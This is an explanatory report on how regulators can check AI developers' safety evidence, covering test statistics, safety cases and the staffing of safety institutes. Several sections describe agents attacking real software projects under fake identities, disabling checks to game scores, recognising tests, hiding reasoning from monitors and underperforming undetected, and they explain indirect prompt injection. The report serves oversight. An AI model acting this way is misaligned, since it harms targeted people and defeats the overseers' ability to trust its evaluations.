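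The formula assumes that the runs are independent, which is seldom true. If 3,000 clean runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and every repeat of a scenario turns out the same way, the developer has really run only 30 tests, and the bound is 10% instead of 0.1%. If the correlation between repeats is only 0.1, the standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. This leaves the equivalent of about 275 independent runs and a bound of 1.1%.

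Zero Energy, AISI's hardest test, is a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of those OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Those results suggest that the model's true success rate on Zero Energy is above roughly 78%, but they are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 runs attacked the same one. A setup error had also given the model a head start, and no security team was watching.

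Test runs can influence one another. In late July, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and real internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nine of the 10 runs appear to have involved Mythos 5, or about 21% of its 43 runs. Those nine runs are not nine separate pieces of evidence, because one agent had left messages, accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity.

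Test runs also differ from ordinary use, so their failure rates can be too high or too low. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from conversations that earlier models handled badly, so the failure rates are higher than in normal traffic. Tests can also understate the risk from attackers, who keep trying until something works. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts at indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an agent. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

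### Leaked answers, gamed scores and recognised tests

If a test's questions are public, the answers may have been in a model's training data, and an agent with internet access can look them up during the test. The usual check is to compare the model's scores on the public questions with its scores on new, unpublished ones of similar difficulty. A much higher score on the public questions suggests that the model memorized some of the answers.

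The US testing centre, then called CAISI, published a study of AI agents cheating on tests in December 2025. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how the centre used AI reviewers to search the transcripts, because there were too many for people to read. Some agents had looked up published solutions to hacking challenges. Others had crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw, or disabled checks in coding tasks. CAISI explains that an agent that can run code can score well in many ways that the test's designer never intended. The centre adapted its own testing and advised others to search their transcripts too. It could use its search to correct inflated scores, but a search that finds no cheating does not prove that no agent cheated, because the reviewers may not recognise an unfamiliar trick.

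AISI was still reporting cheating in July 2026, in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. How much this matters depends on the claim. If an agent looks up answers in a test of a dangerous skill, it seems more skilled than it is, so a claim that it lacks the skill looks weaker than it should. Gaming the scoring in a test of good behaviour makes an agent seem safer than it is.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. In one AISI experiment reported in April 2026, an agent in a sealed test environment worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline, despite measures to prevent this. OpenAI counts how often its models reason in writing about how someone will grade or monitor them. The count misses any such reasoning that a model does not write down. OpenAI also found GPT-6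 Astra less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

A model that recognises a test does not always behave better, since it may do things it would otherwise avoid if it concludes that nothing is real. That conclusion can also be wrong. Anthropic traced four incidents to hacking tests built by one outside partner, in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A reviewer can check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by running the same scenario with and without the signs of a test.

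### Volkswagen

Regulators learned from cars that a product can detect when it is being tested. To approve a new model, they ran it on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a published speed profile. From the 2009 model year onwards, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed this test, meeting the limit of 0.07 grams per mile for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

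Volkswagen's engine software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a laboratory test, the wheels turn while the steering wheel hardly moves, and the speed follows a known pattern. When the readings matched the official test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it weakened them, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen eventually admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

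The study that exposed this fraud was meant to show Europeans that diesel cars could be clean under stricter American rules. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesels on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. They drove one of the cars from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had met the limit in the laboratory of California's air regulator. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, which made faulty equipment an unlikely explanation.

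The results came out in May 2014, but they did not explain the gap. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that emissions on the road were still too high. It varied its laboratory tests to find out why. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators had threatened not to approve its 2016 diesels. The admission came about 16 months after the results showed a clear discrepancy, even though regulators could buy the cars and had the power to block their sale.

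The US Environmental Protection Agency then told all carmakers that it would add tests under normal driving conditions, and declined to describe them in advance. The European Union was already developing road tests and introduced them from September 2017. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. Since 2020, the European Commission has also been able to test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

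Much of this applies to AI. A system can use cues from a fixed, familiar test to tell testing from use. Repeating Volkswagen's laboratory test would only have confirmed the misleading numbers, but a different kind of test, with three cars and a modest budget, showed they were misleading. Surprise tests and varied conditions make sense for AI models too.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, so investigators could look for the code and for the people who had approved it. A model, by contrast, can learn to tell tests from use without anyone planning it, and the ability may be spread across the whole network rather than contained in a separate piece of code.

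AI behaviour is also harder to measure than car emissions. The equipment on the back of the Jetta measured nitrogen oxides directly, but a tester who wants to know what an AI agent would do unobserved has to infer it from behaviour that the test may have altered. Road tests of cars are fairly harmless, while AISI's closest equivalent, a hacking test with real internet access, ended with agents targeting real people. Developers can look for problems in records of ordinary use, but outsiders generally cannot see those records.

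### When someone else runs the test

OpenAI and AISI reached opposite conclusions about whether GPT-6 Astra keeps to its instructions better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said in its system card of 3 September that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

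AISI had tested the same model before release, prompted by incidents like its own in July. It told the model only to complete a hacking evaluation, and used other AI models to simulate the entire environment so no action could reach a real system. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that it also switched off OpenAI's classifiers to see what the model would attempt without them. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra carried out a full attack on an outside software project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra wrote malicious code, submitted it under fake identities and sometimes argued against accurate security reviews.

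Both results can be true because OpenAI's sample was closer to everyday work, while AISI concentrated on a rare situation in which earlier models had gone badly wrong. But someone who read only the system card would not have guessed that the new model did worse in that situation, and AISI's results came out 25 days after the release.

AISI also found that clearer instructions helped. When it told Astra explicitly that anything not listed was out of scope, full attacks in the ten scenarios most likely to trigger them fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. That drop is far too large to be due to chance, though the true rate with the clearer instructions could still be as high as 20%. AISI could not rule out that Astra had recognised the simulation and changed its behaviour as a result. Astra also often asked for permission and received only an automated message telling it to use its best judgement,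 whereas a human supervisor would presumably have said no.

In October AISI published a separate analysis of why Mythos 5 had attacked a real project in July. AISI's own test design was part of the cause. Some prompts gave the agent the false impression that no solution existed within the rules, and OpenAI notes that AISI had not told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. Neither flaw fully explains the misbehavior, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

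Independent reviewers can also work from existing results. In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. This confirmed Anthropic's claim of a jump in exploit development, the skill of turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI also explained why some sceptics had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as good as Mythos. They had often relied on scores for the early version, or on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

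Epoch AI could not confirm an equally large jump in finding new flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in free usage to organisations that searched their software, so the increase may partly reflect more searching. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI took many of its benchmark scores from the developers' own publications, so its review is a better check on Anthropic's interpretation than on the underlying numbers.

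Different testers can give quite different impressions of the same model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, used current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Success on the easy tasks rose from 14% for the earlier model to 63% for Astra, but Astra solved none of the tasks in the top tier. AISI's hardest test was by then too easy for Astra. Both testers found that the model had improved a great deal, but a regulator who needed to know what it still could not do would learn more from Irregular's results.

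An institute's score for the same model can change between reports. AISI's April post gave Mythos Preview 73% on expert tasks, while Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives it 68.6%, from AISI's next report. AISI's suite has 95 tasks in four tiers. If the tiers are of similar size, one task is worth about four points, so a difference this small means very little.

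Joint exercises could measure how far testers disagree, but so far they have been run for other purposes. When the British and American institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together in late 2024, each mostly ran its own tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable. A 2025 exercise by an international network of institutes was meant to improve methods for testing agents. In July 2026 the British and American bodies jointly found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models at hacking, but their shared verdict doesn't show how much their findings would have differed if they had worked separately.

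Medical laboratories routinely measure how closely their results agree. An organiser sends them all the same sample, they analyse it without seeing one another's answers, and the organiser compares the results. A similar check for AI would require several institutes to run the same tasks on the same version of a model, with the same budget, and publish their scores before conferring.

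## Reviewing the argument of a safety case

Even if every test result is right, the results may not support the developer's conclusion. In a safety case, the developer writes out the argument from the results to the conclusion, so a reviewer can check it one step at a time. Much of this checking is careful reading, which a judge or an official can do without a technical degree, but judging the evidence for a particular step usually requires someone who knows the subject.

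### Taking an argument apart

Suppose a developer wants to release a model and submits a short safety case, invented here for illustration. The top claim is that no novice will get serious help with a bioweapon from the model in the next six months. The developer supports it with five claims:

| Claim | Evidence | A fact that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A novice would need about 30 dangerous answers, not one or two | Written opinions from eight biologists | One answer that removes the hardest step |
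| The classifiers block 99% of dangerous requests | 5,000 attempts by hired attackers, of which 40 succeeded | A method of attack that nobody tried |
| All requests pass through the classifiers | Logs from every service on the company's list | A service missing from the list |
| The company will notice any working jailbreak and fix it within a week | Records of 14 jailbreaks, all fixed within a week of discovery | A jailbreak that circulated unnoticed for months |
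| Nobody can steal the weights | A security firm's failed attempt to break in | An employee who is able to copy them |

The reviewer first asks what the top claim leaves out. This claim doesn't cover trained biologists or anything that happens after six months.

The reviewer then asks how the supporting claims work together. The first two look strong if each dangerous request has an independent 1% chance of getting through, because a novice who needed 30 answers would have to make about 3,000 requests, and somebody would probably notice. But a universal jailbreak works nearly every time, so a novice who had one might need only about 30 requests. The case therefore depends heavily on the company noticing jailbreaks.

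The evidence for that claim is 14 jailbreaks that the company noticed. They show that it fixes jailbreaks quickly once it knows about them, but not how many it missed. The claim is therefore unsupported, even though every box in the table is filled. The reviewer could ask for a better test, in which testers use 20 working jailbreaks without warning the monitoring team and then count how many the team spots.

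Some assumptions will be missing from the document. The biologists may have pictured a novice working alone, without a second AI model from another company. The security firm may have tried to get in only from outside. Someone also had to draw up the list of services, and Anthropic made a mistake at that step with its contractors' platforms. A good way to find such assumptions is to look for defeaters, which are facts that would make a step fail even if its evidence is accurate.

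Finally, the reviewer has to decide how much confidence is left. Say it is 90% for each of the first two claims, 95% for the logs, 95% for security, and 50% for noticing jailbreaks. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 37%.

If the claims aren't independent, the probability that they all hold could be anywhere from 20% to 50%. It is at least 20% because the doubts about the individual claims add up to 80%, and at most 50% because the claims can't be more likely to hold together than the weakest one is alone. If the planted jailbreaks raised confidence in the weakest claim to 90%, the product of the probabilities would rise to 66%, so the reviewer knows to ask for that evidence first.

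The 37% is the chance that the argument works, which is different from the chance that the release is safe. A reviewer can reject the argument and still believe its conclusion, because the release could be safe for some other reason. For example, the company might miss most jailbreaks, but no novice ever tries to use one.

### How well people find the flaws

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for bad reasoning in real safety arguments, including one for European air traffic and one for a Swiss nuclear waste repository. They sorted what they found into types, such as leaving out key evidence, generalising from too few cases, and drawing a conclusion that the evidence doesn't quite support. They wrote the list for engineers with no training in logic. The paper shows that published safety arguments contain mistakes a careful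 reader can find, but it doesn't measure how many a typical reader would miss.

AI developers make similar mistakes. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, Anthropic corrected a passage about attacks on its monitoring system. The correction made clear that testers had attacked one key component, not the full system. A reviewer who knew little about monitoring could have caught this by comparing the passage with the test record.

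Reviewers can be tested by planting flaws in a safety case and counting how many they find. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on a full safety case, and the closest evidence comes from medical journals. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter et al., 2008) inserted nine major errors into each of three research papers and sent the papers to about 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors. Training made little difference to how many errors reviewers found.

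If safety reviewers did no better than volunteers reviewing for a journal, each would find about 29% of the serious flaws. Three working separately would together find about 64% if every flaw were equally easy to spot, and fewer in practice, because the hard ones are hard for everybody. Reviewers of a safety case may do better because they may have weeks to work and can question the people who wrote it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that one expert will find most of the problems.

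Researchers have also planted flaws in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team without them failed. Anthropic later cited this kind of experiment as evidence that its own audits would expose a model with dangerous goals. METR replied in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding it is weak evidence that auditors would catch something rare or subtle.

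Putting numbers on confidence, as in the example above, doesn't replace judgement either. Graydon and Holloway (2017) examined twelve published methods in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments*. Most of the methods use networks of probabilities or related ways of combining evidence. The inventors had usually supported each method with one worked example that gave a sensible answer. Graydon and Holloway altered those examples and showed that every method could produce implausible results. They concluded that the methods need more testing before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. The product above is useful for finding the weak step, but a regulator shouldn't treat 66% as a measurement.

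### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech by the judge Charles Haddon-Cave, who had led the official review of the loss as a barrister.

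The aircraft had a safety case that should have caught this danger, which it listed as Hazard H73. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. But according to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems never properly assessed H73. The company left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the work.

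QinetiQ could have discovered otherwise by reading the documents. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that QinetiQ supported the sign-off in late 2004 without reading any of BAE Systems' reports, and sent an inadequately briefed person to a critical meeting. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated the fire risk as tolerable.

Without special knowledge of aircraft, a reviewer could have traced the claim that the Nimrod was safe from fire back to its evidence and found an entry marked "Open". Counting the open entries would have been enough to stop the sign-off.

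The people writing the Nimrod safety case did not look for dangers because they did not expect to find any. Bruxelles2 (2009), a defence news site, quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that those involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case had become a paperwork exercise. A long clean record is some evidence of safety, but the people writing the case were supposed to find dangers that the record had not yet revealed.

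Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", make them much shorter and easier to understand, and have the people responsible for the aircraft write them instead of contracting the work out. He also called for an independent military airworthiness regulator, which the government set up in 2010. QinetiQ commissioned its own review from Sir Robert Nelson, a retired judge, and created the post of group safety director on his recommendation, according to GovConWire (2010).

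### Whether the format encourages wishful thinking

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the format itself encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. An engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will probably find some. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, by searching systematically for ways it could cause an accident.

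Buhl and colleagues, who advocate safety cases, acknowledge in a 2024 paper the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance, and that there is little evidence on how well they work. They point out that such evidence is hard to get when accidents are rare, and that practitioners mostly consider the method effective. They also argue that writing an argument down exposes hidden gaps. The older approach, in which companies followed fixed design rules, lost favour after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because it didn't push developers to think about the safety of the whole system.

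The practitioners' opinion is weak evidence, since the people who produced the Nimrod case were presumably satisfied with it too. The argument about hidden gaps is stronger, because the Nimrod case listed hazard H73 and Haddon-Cave could identify exactly where the reasoning about it had stopped.

Other advocates have tried to build Leveson's advice into the format. In eliminative argumentation, developed by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein at Carnegie Mellon University, the author lists reasons to doubt each claim, and confidence grows only as evidence removes them. Buhl and colleagues at AISI want a red team to attack the argument before the case reaches the decision-maker. If the red team finds a serious flaw, the case goes back to the author.

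Both measures should help, though neither fully answers Leveson's criticism. An author can list only the doubts that occur to them, and a red team that starts from the author's document may never consider a danger that the author left out. It would be safer for the reviewer to write their own list of ways the system could cause harm before reading the developer's.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

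Anthropic's risk reports are the best available test of how this works for AI. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 and similar models posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means acting against the developer's intentions in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. An internal team and METR both reviewed the report. Little depended on the result, because Anthropic (2025) had determined that Opus 4 was below the capability threshold at which its policy would require such a report.

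Anthropic considered nine routes to disaster, such as a model planting faults in safety research or copying itself outside the company. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

METR received the unredacted report, the internal review, samples of test data, and written and spoken answers to its questions. Its main objection was that concealing a bad goal might not be a complex task. A model could learn in training never to write about the goal, so reading its chain of thought would not reveal it. METR thought this unlikely in Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

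METR's most useful step was asking a follow-up question. It had sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not put pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model punished for writing down bad intentions may learn to hide them. Anthropic answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic had apparently believed its first answer, and a reviewer who accepted it would have relied on a mistake.

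METR also had no way to verify the estimates it received of how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the list, but had managed to interview only one by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

METR's review changed the report considerably. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. The review did not change the report's conclusion, which METR accepted.

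The next round, on Claude Opus 4.6, took three weeks in February and March 2026. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR rated 15 claims and agreed or mostly agreed with 14. It was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. This uncertainty mattered because Anthropic's case on three of the eight routes to disaster relied on those tests. METR suspected that the model could tell that many test scenarios were artificial. It also pointed to misbehaviour that the tests had not caught, and reasoned that there might be more.

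METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had initially answered differently, with three saying this was likely and two saying it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR could not tell whether they had reconsidered or felt pressure to conform.

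Anthropic also volunteered to METR that one of its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This disclosure made the model slightly less worrying, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments. Anthropic also volunteered that its automated search for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, though staff had done a basic check of those by hand.

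After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR advised Anthropic to extend monitoring of its programming tool, Claude Code, from 10% of use towards 100%.

In May, METR (2026) was harsher about a different argument, made in the section of Anthropic's February report on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It found that the staff survey was too small and coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Other evidence, including its own tests of the model, led it to agree that the risk was very low.

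In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under tighter limits. They had only the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz summarized their verdict as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low.

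METR disputed many steps in these reports but accepted the overall verdict of low risk every time, including in November, when it thought an early-warning threshold might already have been crossed. The verdicts may all have been right, but METR's approvals can't show whether it would reject an unsound claim. Its objections are better evidence of its ability, because they were specific and several led Anthropic to change its text.

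METR wrote that it was also more confident about Opus 4.6 because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A regulator deciding before release would not have had that evidence, and would have had to rely more on the steps that METR found weak.

### Whether anyone can write a full safety case yet

In early 2025, Buhl and colleagues at AISI wrote that full safety cases were not yet possible. They hoped to develop them by sketching arguments for particular systems and turning the best into templates. The questions they left open included how to quantify confidence, how far an argument or test result applies to new situations, and whether future models might deliberately underperform.

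Developers' arguments have since become much more detailed. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic distinguished known bad behaviour from behaviour it might have missed, and behaviour that appears in every context from behaviour that appears only in some. For each kind, it argued separately about how likely the behaviour was and whether the company would stop the harm in time. This gives a reviewer far more to assess than a list of test scores does.

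The old questions are still mostly open, though. Anthropic listed as limitations that its models might be better at covert action and recognise tests more often than it believed, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. The evidence on deliberate underperformance is more worrying than in 2025, since OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra can do it without its monitors detecting it.

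Developers also haven't settled how to word the top claim. "Very low but not negligible" gives a reviewer no number to test, and in March METR complained that Anthropic had not given even a rough sense of how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its claim that the model had no dangerous goals. Until a developer says in advance what result would change its mind, a reviewer can find weak steps in the argument but can't say how many would be enough to reject the argument.

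## Staff, pay and budgets at AI safety institutes and the EU AI Office

METR needed weeks or months of skilled work to check a single report or answer a single question about Anthropic. A government that wants to check several developers' claims this closely at the same time needs many people who can do this work. The table compares AISI, CAISI and the AI Office.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
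|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | about 250 (August 2025) | perhaps 40 (estimate, explained below) | 145 (July 2026) |
| Technical staff | about 90 (August 2025), later over 100 | unknown | most of the 38 in the safety unit (July 2026) |
| Budget | £66m a year, plus £120m announced in October 2026 | $10m a year, or $15m with a loan (fiscal 2026) | €46.5m, probably not annual (reported in 2025) |
| Top pay | £145,000 in job adverts | $195,200 on the ordinary federal scale (2025) | about $120,000, lightly taxed (2025) |
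| Legal power over developers | none | none | can demand documents and model access, and impose fines (since August 2026) |

Comparable figures for other countries are hard to find, partly because many governments added the work to existing organisations. In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its institute. Singapore gave the job to a university research centre it had set up in 2022 with S$50 million. Japan's institute sits inside a government IT agency, India's is a network of universities and other partners, and China's counterpart is an association of existing research bodies. A headcount for any of these would depend heavily on who was counted as staff.

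### Why the published figures disagree

The Star reported in May 2026 that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had roughly 100 employees, but it probably counted only technical staff. AISI had already reported about 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article in Transformer, a news site about AI policy. AISI's website mentions more than 100 technical staff and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately.

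The figure of £66 million a year also comes from AISI's website. It excludes AISI's priority access to public supercomputers worth more than £1.5 billion, which CAISSI would have to match from its own budget or borrow from another agency. The government promised AISI a further £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That would raise AISI's annual funding by about 45% if spread over four years.

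The American centre's budget is $10 million or $15 million, depending on whether a loan is counted. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Washington think tank IFP adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, because the loan covered two years. The lower figure is the better guide to what the centre can rely on, since the loan period ended with fiscal 2026. Whether the loan is counted also explains why comparisons with Britain's AISI differ. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the centre's budget at about an eighth of AISI's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's at almost six times the centre's.

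CAISI's headcount has to be estimated. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if the centre spent nothing on computing or contractors. The number could be higher if many staff are junior or on loan from other agencies. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff, which would put CAISI below 80.

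Three reports from 2026 give different staff numbers for the AI Office's safety unit. The Next Web reported 36 people at the end of July. At almost the same time, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported 38, citing a Commission official. Before August, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen had told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Some people may have left, or the counts may treat trainees and seconded officials differently. The gap of a few people hardly affects any conclusion about the unit's capacity.

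A separate team of 34 handles regulation and compliance, bringing the two teams' total to 72. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people at the AI Office work on enforcement, which is roughly the size of either team alone.

### Hiring and pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) supplements the low pay of the British civil service. According to its careers page, the salary for a technical job consists of a base salary and a "technical talent allowance", which staff receive as ordinary pay. Adverts have offered up to £145,000, more than half of which was the allowance. AISI also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, so the allowance doesn't raise an employee's pension.

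AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but some jobs require security clearance. The usual levels of clearance require about two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level requires about ten, so a researcher who has just moved to the UK may be unable to do the most secret work.

The AI Office's rules on pay and hiring are much tighter than AISI's. According to Transformer, the Office's job adverts in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000. EU staff pay very little tax, so the gap with AISI is smaller than it looks, but technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. The Office can hire only EU citizens and faces informal pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Hiring takes months, and some candidates have taken other jobs while waiting.

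In autumn 2025, the AI Office still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. It had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. By the end of July 2026, it had 145 staff.

The AI Office has still attracted some good people. Its safety unit recruited Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. But at least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025.

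The Commission has asked for 38 more posts at the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 enforcement jobs during 2027. These are presumably the same posts, so adding the two numbers would count them twice. The contracts last one year at first, and the Commission can extend them to six years in total. It can also postpone or cancel the recruitment if it does not get the money.

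Applicants need thorough knowledge of one EU language and satisfactory knowledge of a second. They register in a database, which officials search when a vacancy arises. The officials may then invite the best matches to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. The call covers technologists, lawyers, paralegals and operations specialists, so the number of recruits who can test a model may be well below 40.

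Fixed terms help a regulator bring in people with recent experience, but a one-year contract is a poor offer to an engineer with a secure job in London or San Francisco. A dispute over a fine could also easily last more than a year, and the person who ran the original tests might have left by the time a court wanted them explained.

The ordinary US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in Washington in 2025. AISI's £145,000 is worth about $196,000 at the exchange rate Transformer used. Top pay is almost the same, so it probably can't explain why AISI is so much larger. The size of the two budgets is a more likely explanation.

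Low pay relative to industry is still a problem for both. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to recruit them for "tours of duty", short periods of government service. Special hiring authorities already allow salaries above the ordinary maximum, and IFP thinks senior researchers would need them.

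Although CAISI is small, Transformer reports that many people rate its technical staff among the best in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI.

### CAISSI's directors and the White House

CAISI had two directors in four months and has had only an acting one since. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then replaced him within days with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. The only reason The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quotes from the department is a wish to move in a different direction. Transformer reported that the White House had intervened and that observers attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

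Chris Fall resigned as CAISI director in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman became acting head while continuing to direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. In November, ABC News reported that CAISI still had no permanent director.

AISI's leadership has also changed. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Adam Beaumont, the former head of AI at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director, replacing Oliver Ilott. He started in September 2025. The institute's careers page now lists Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist.

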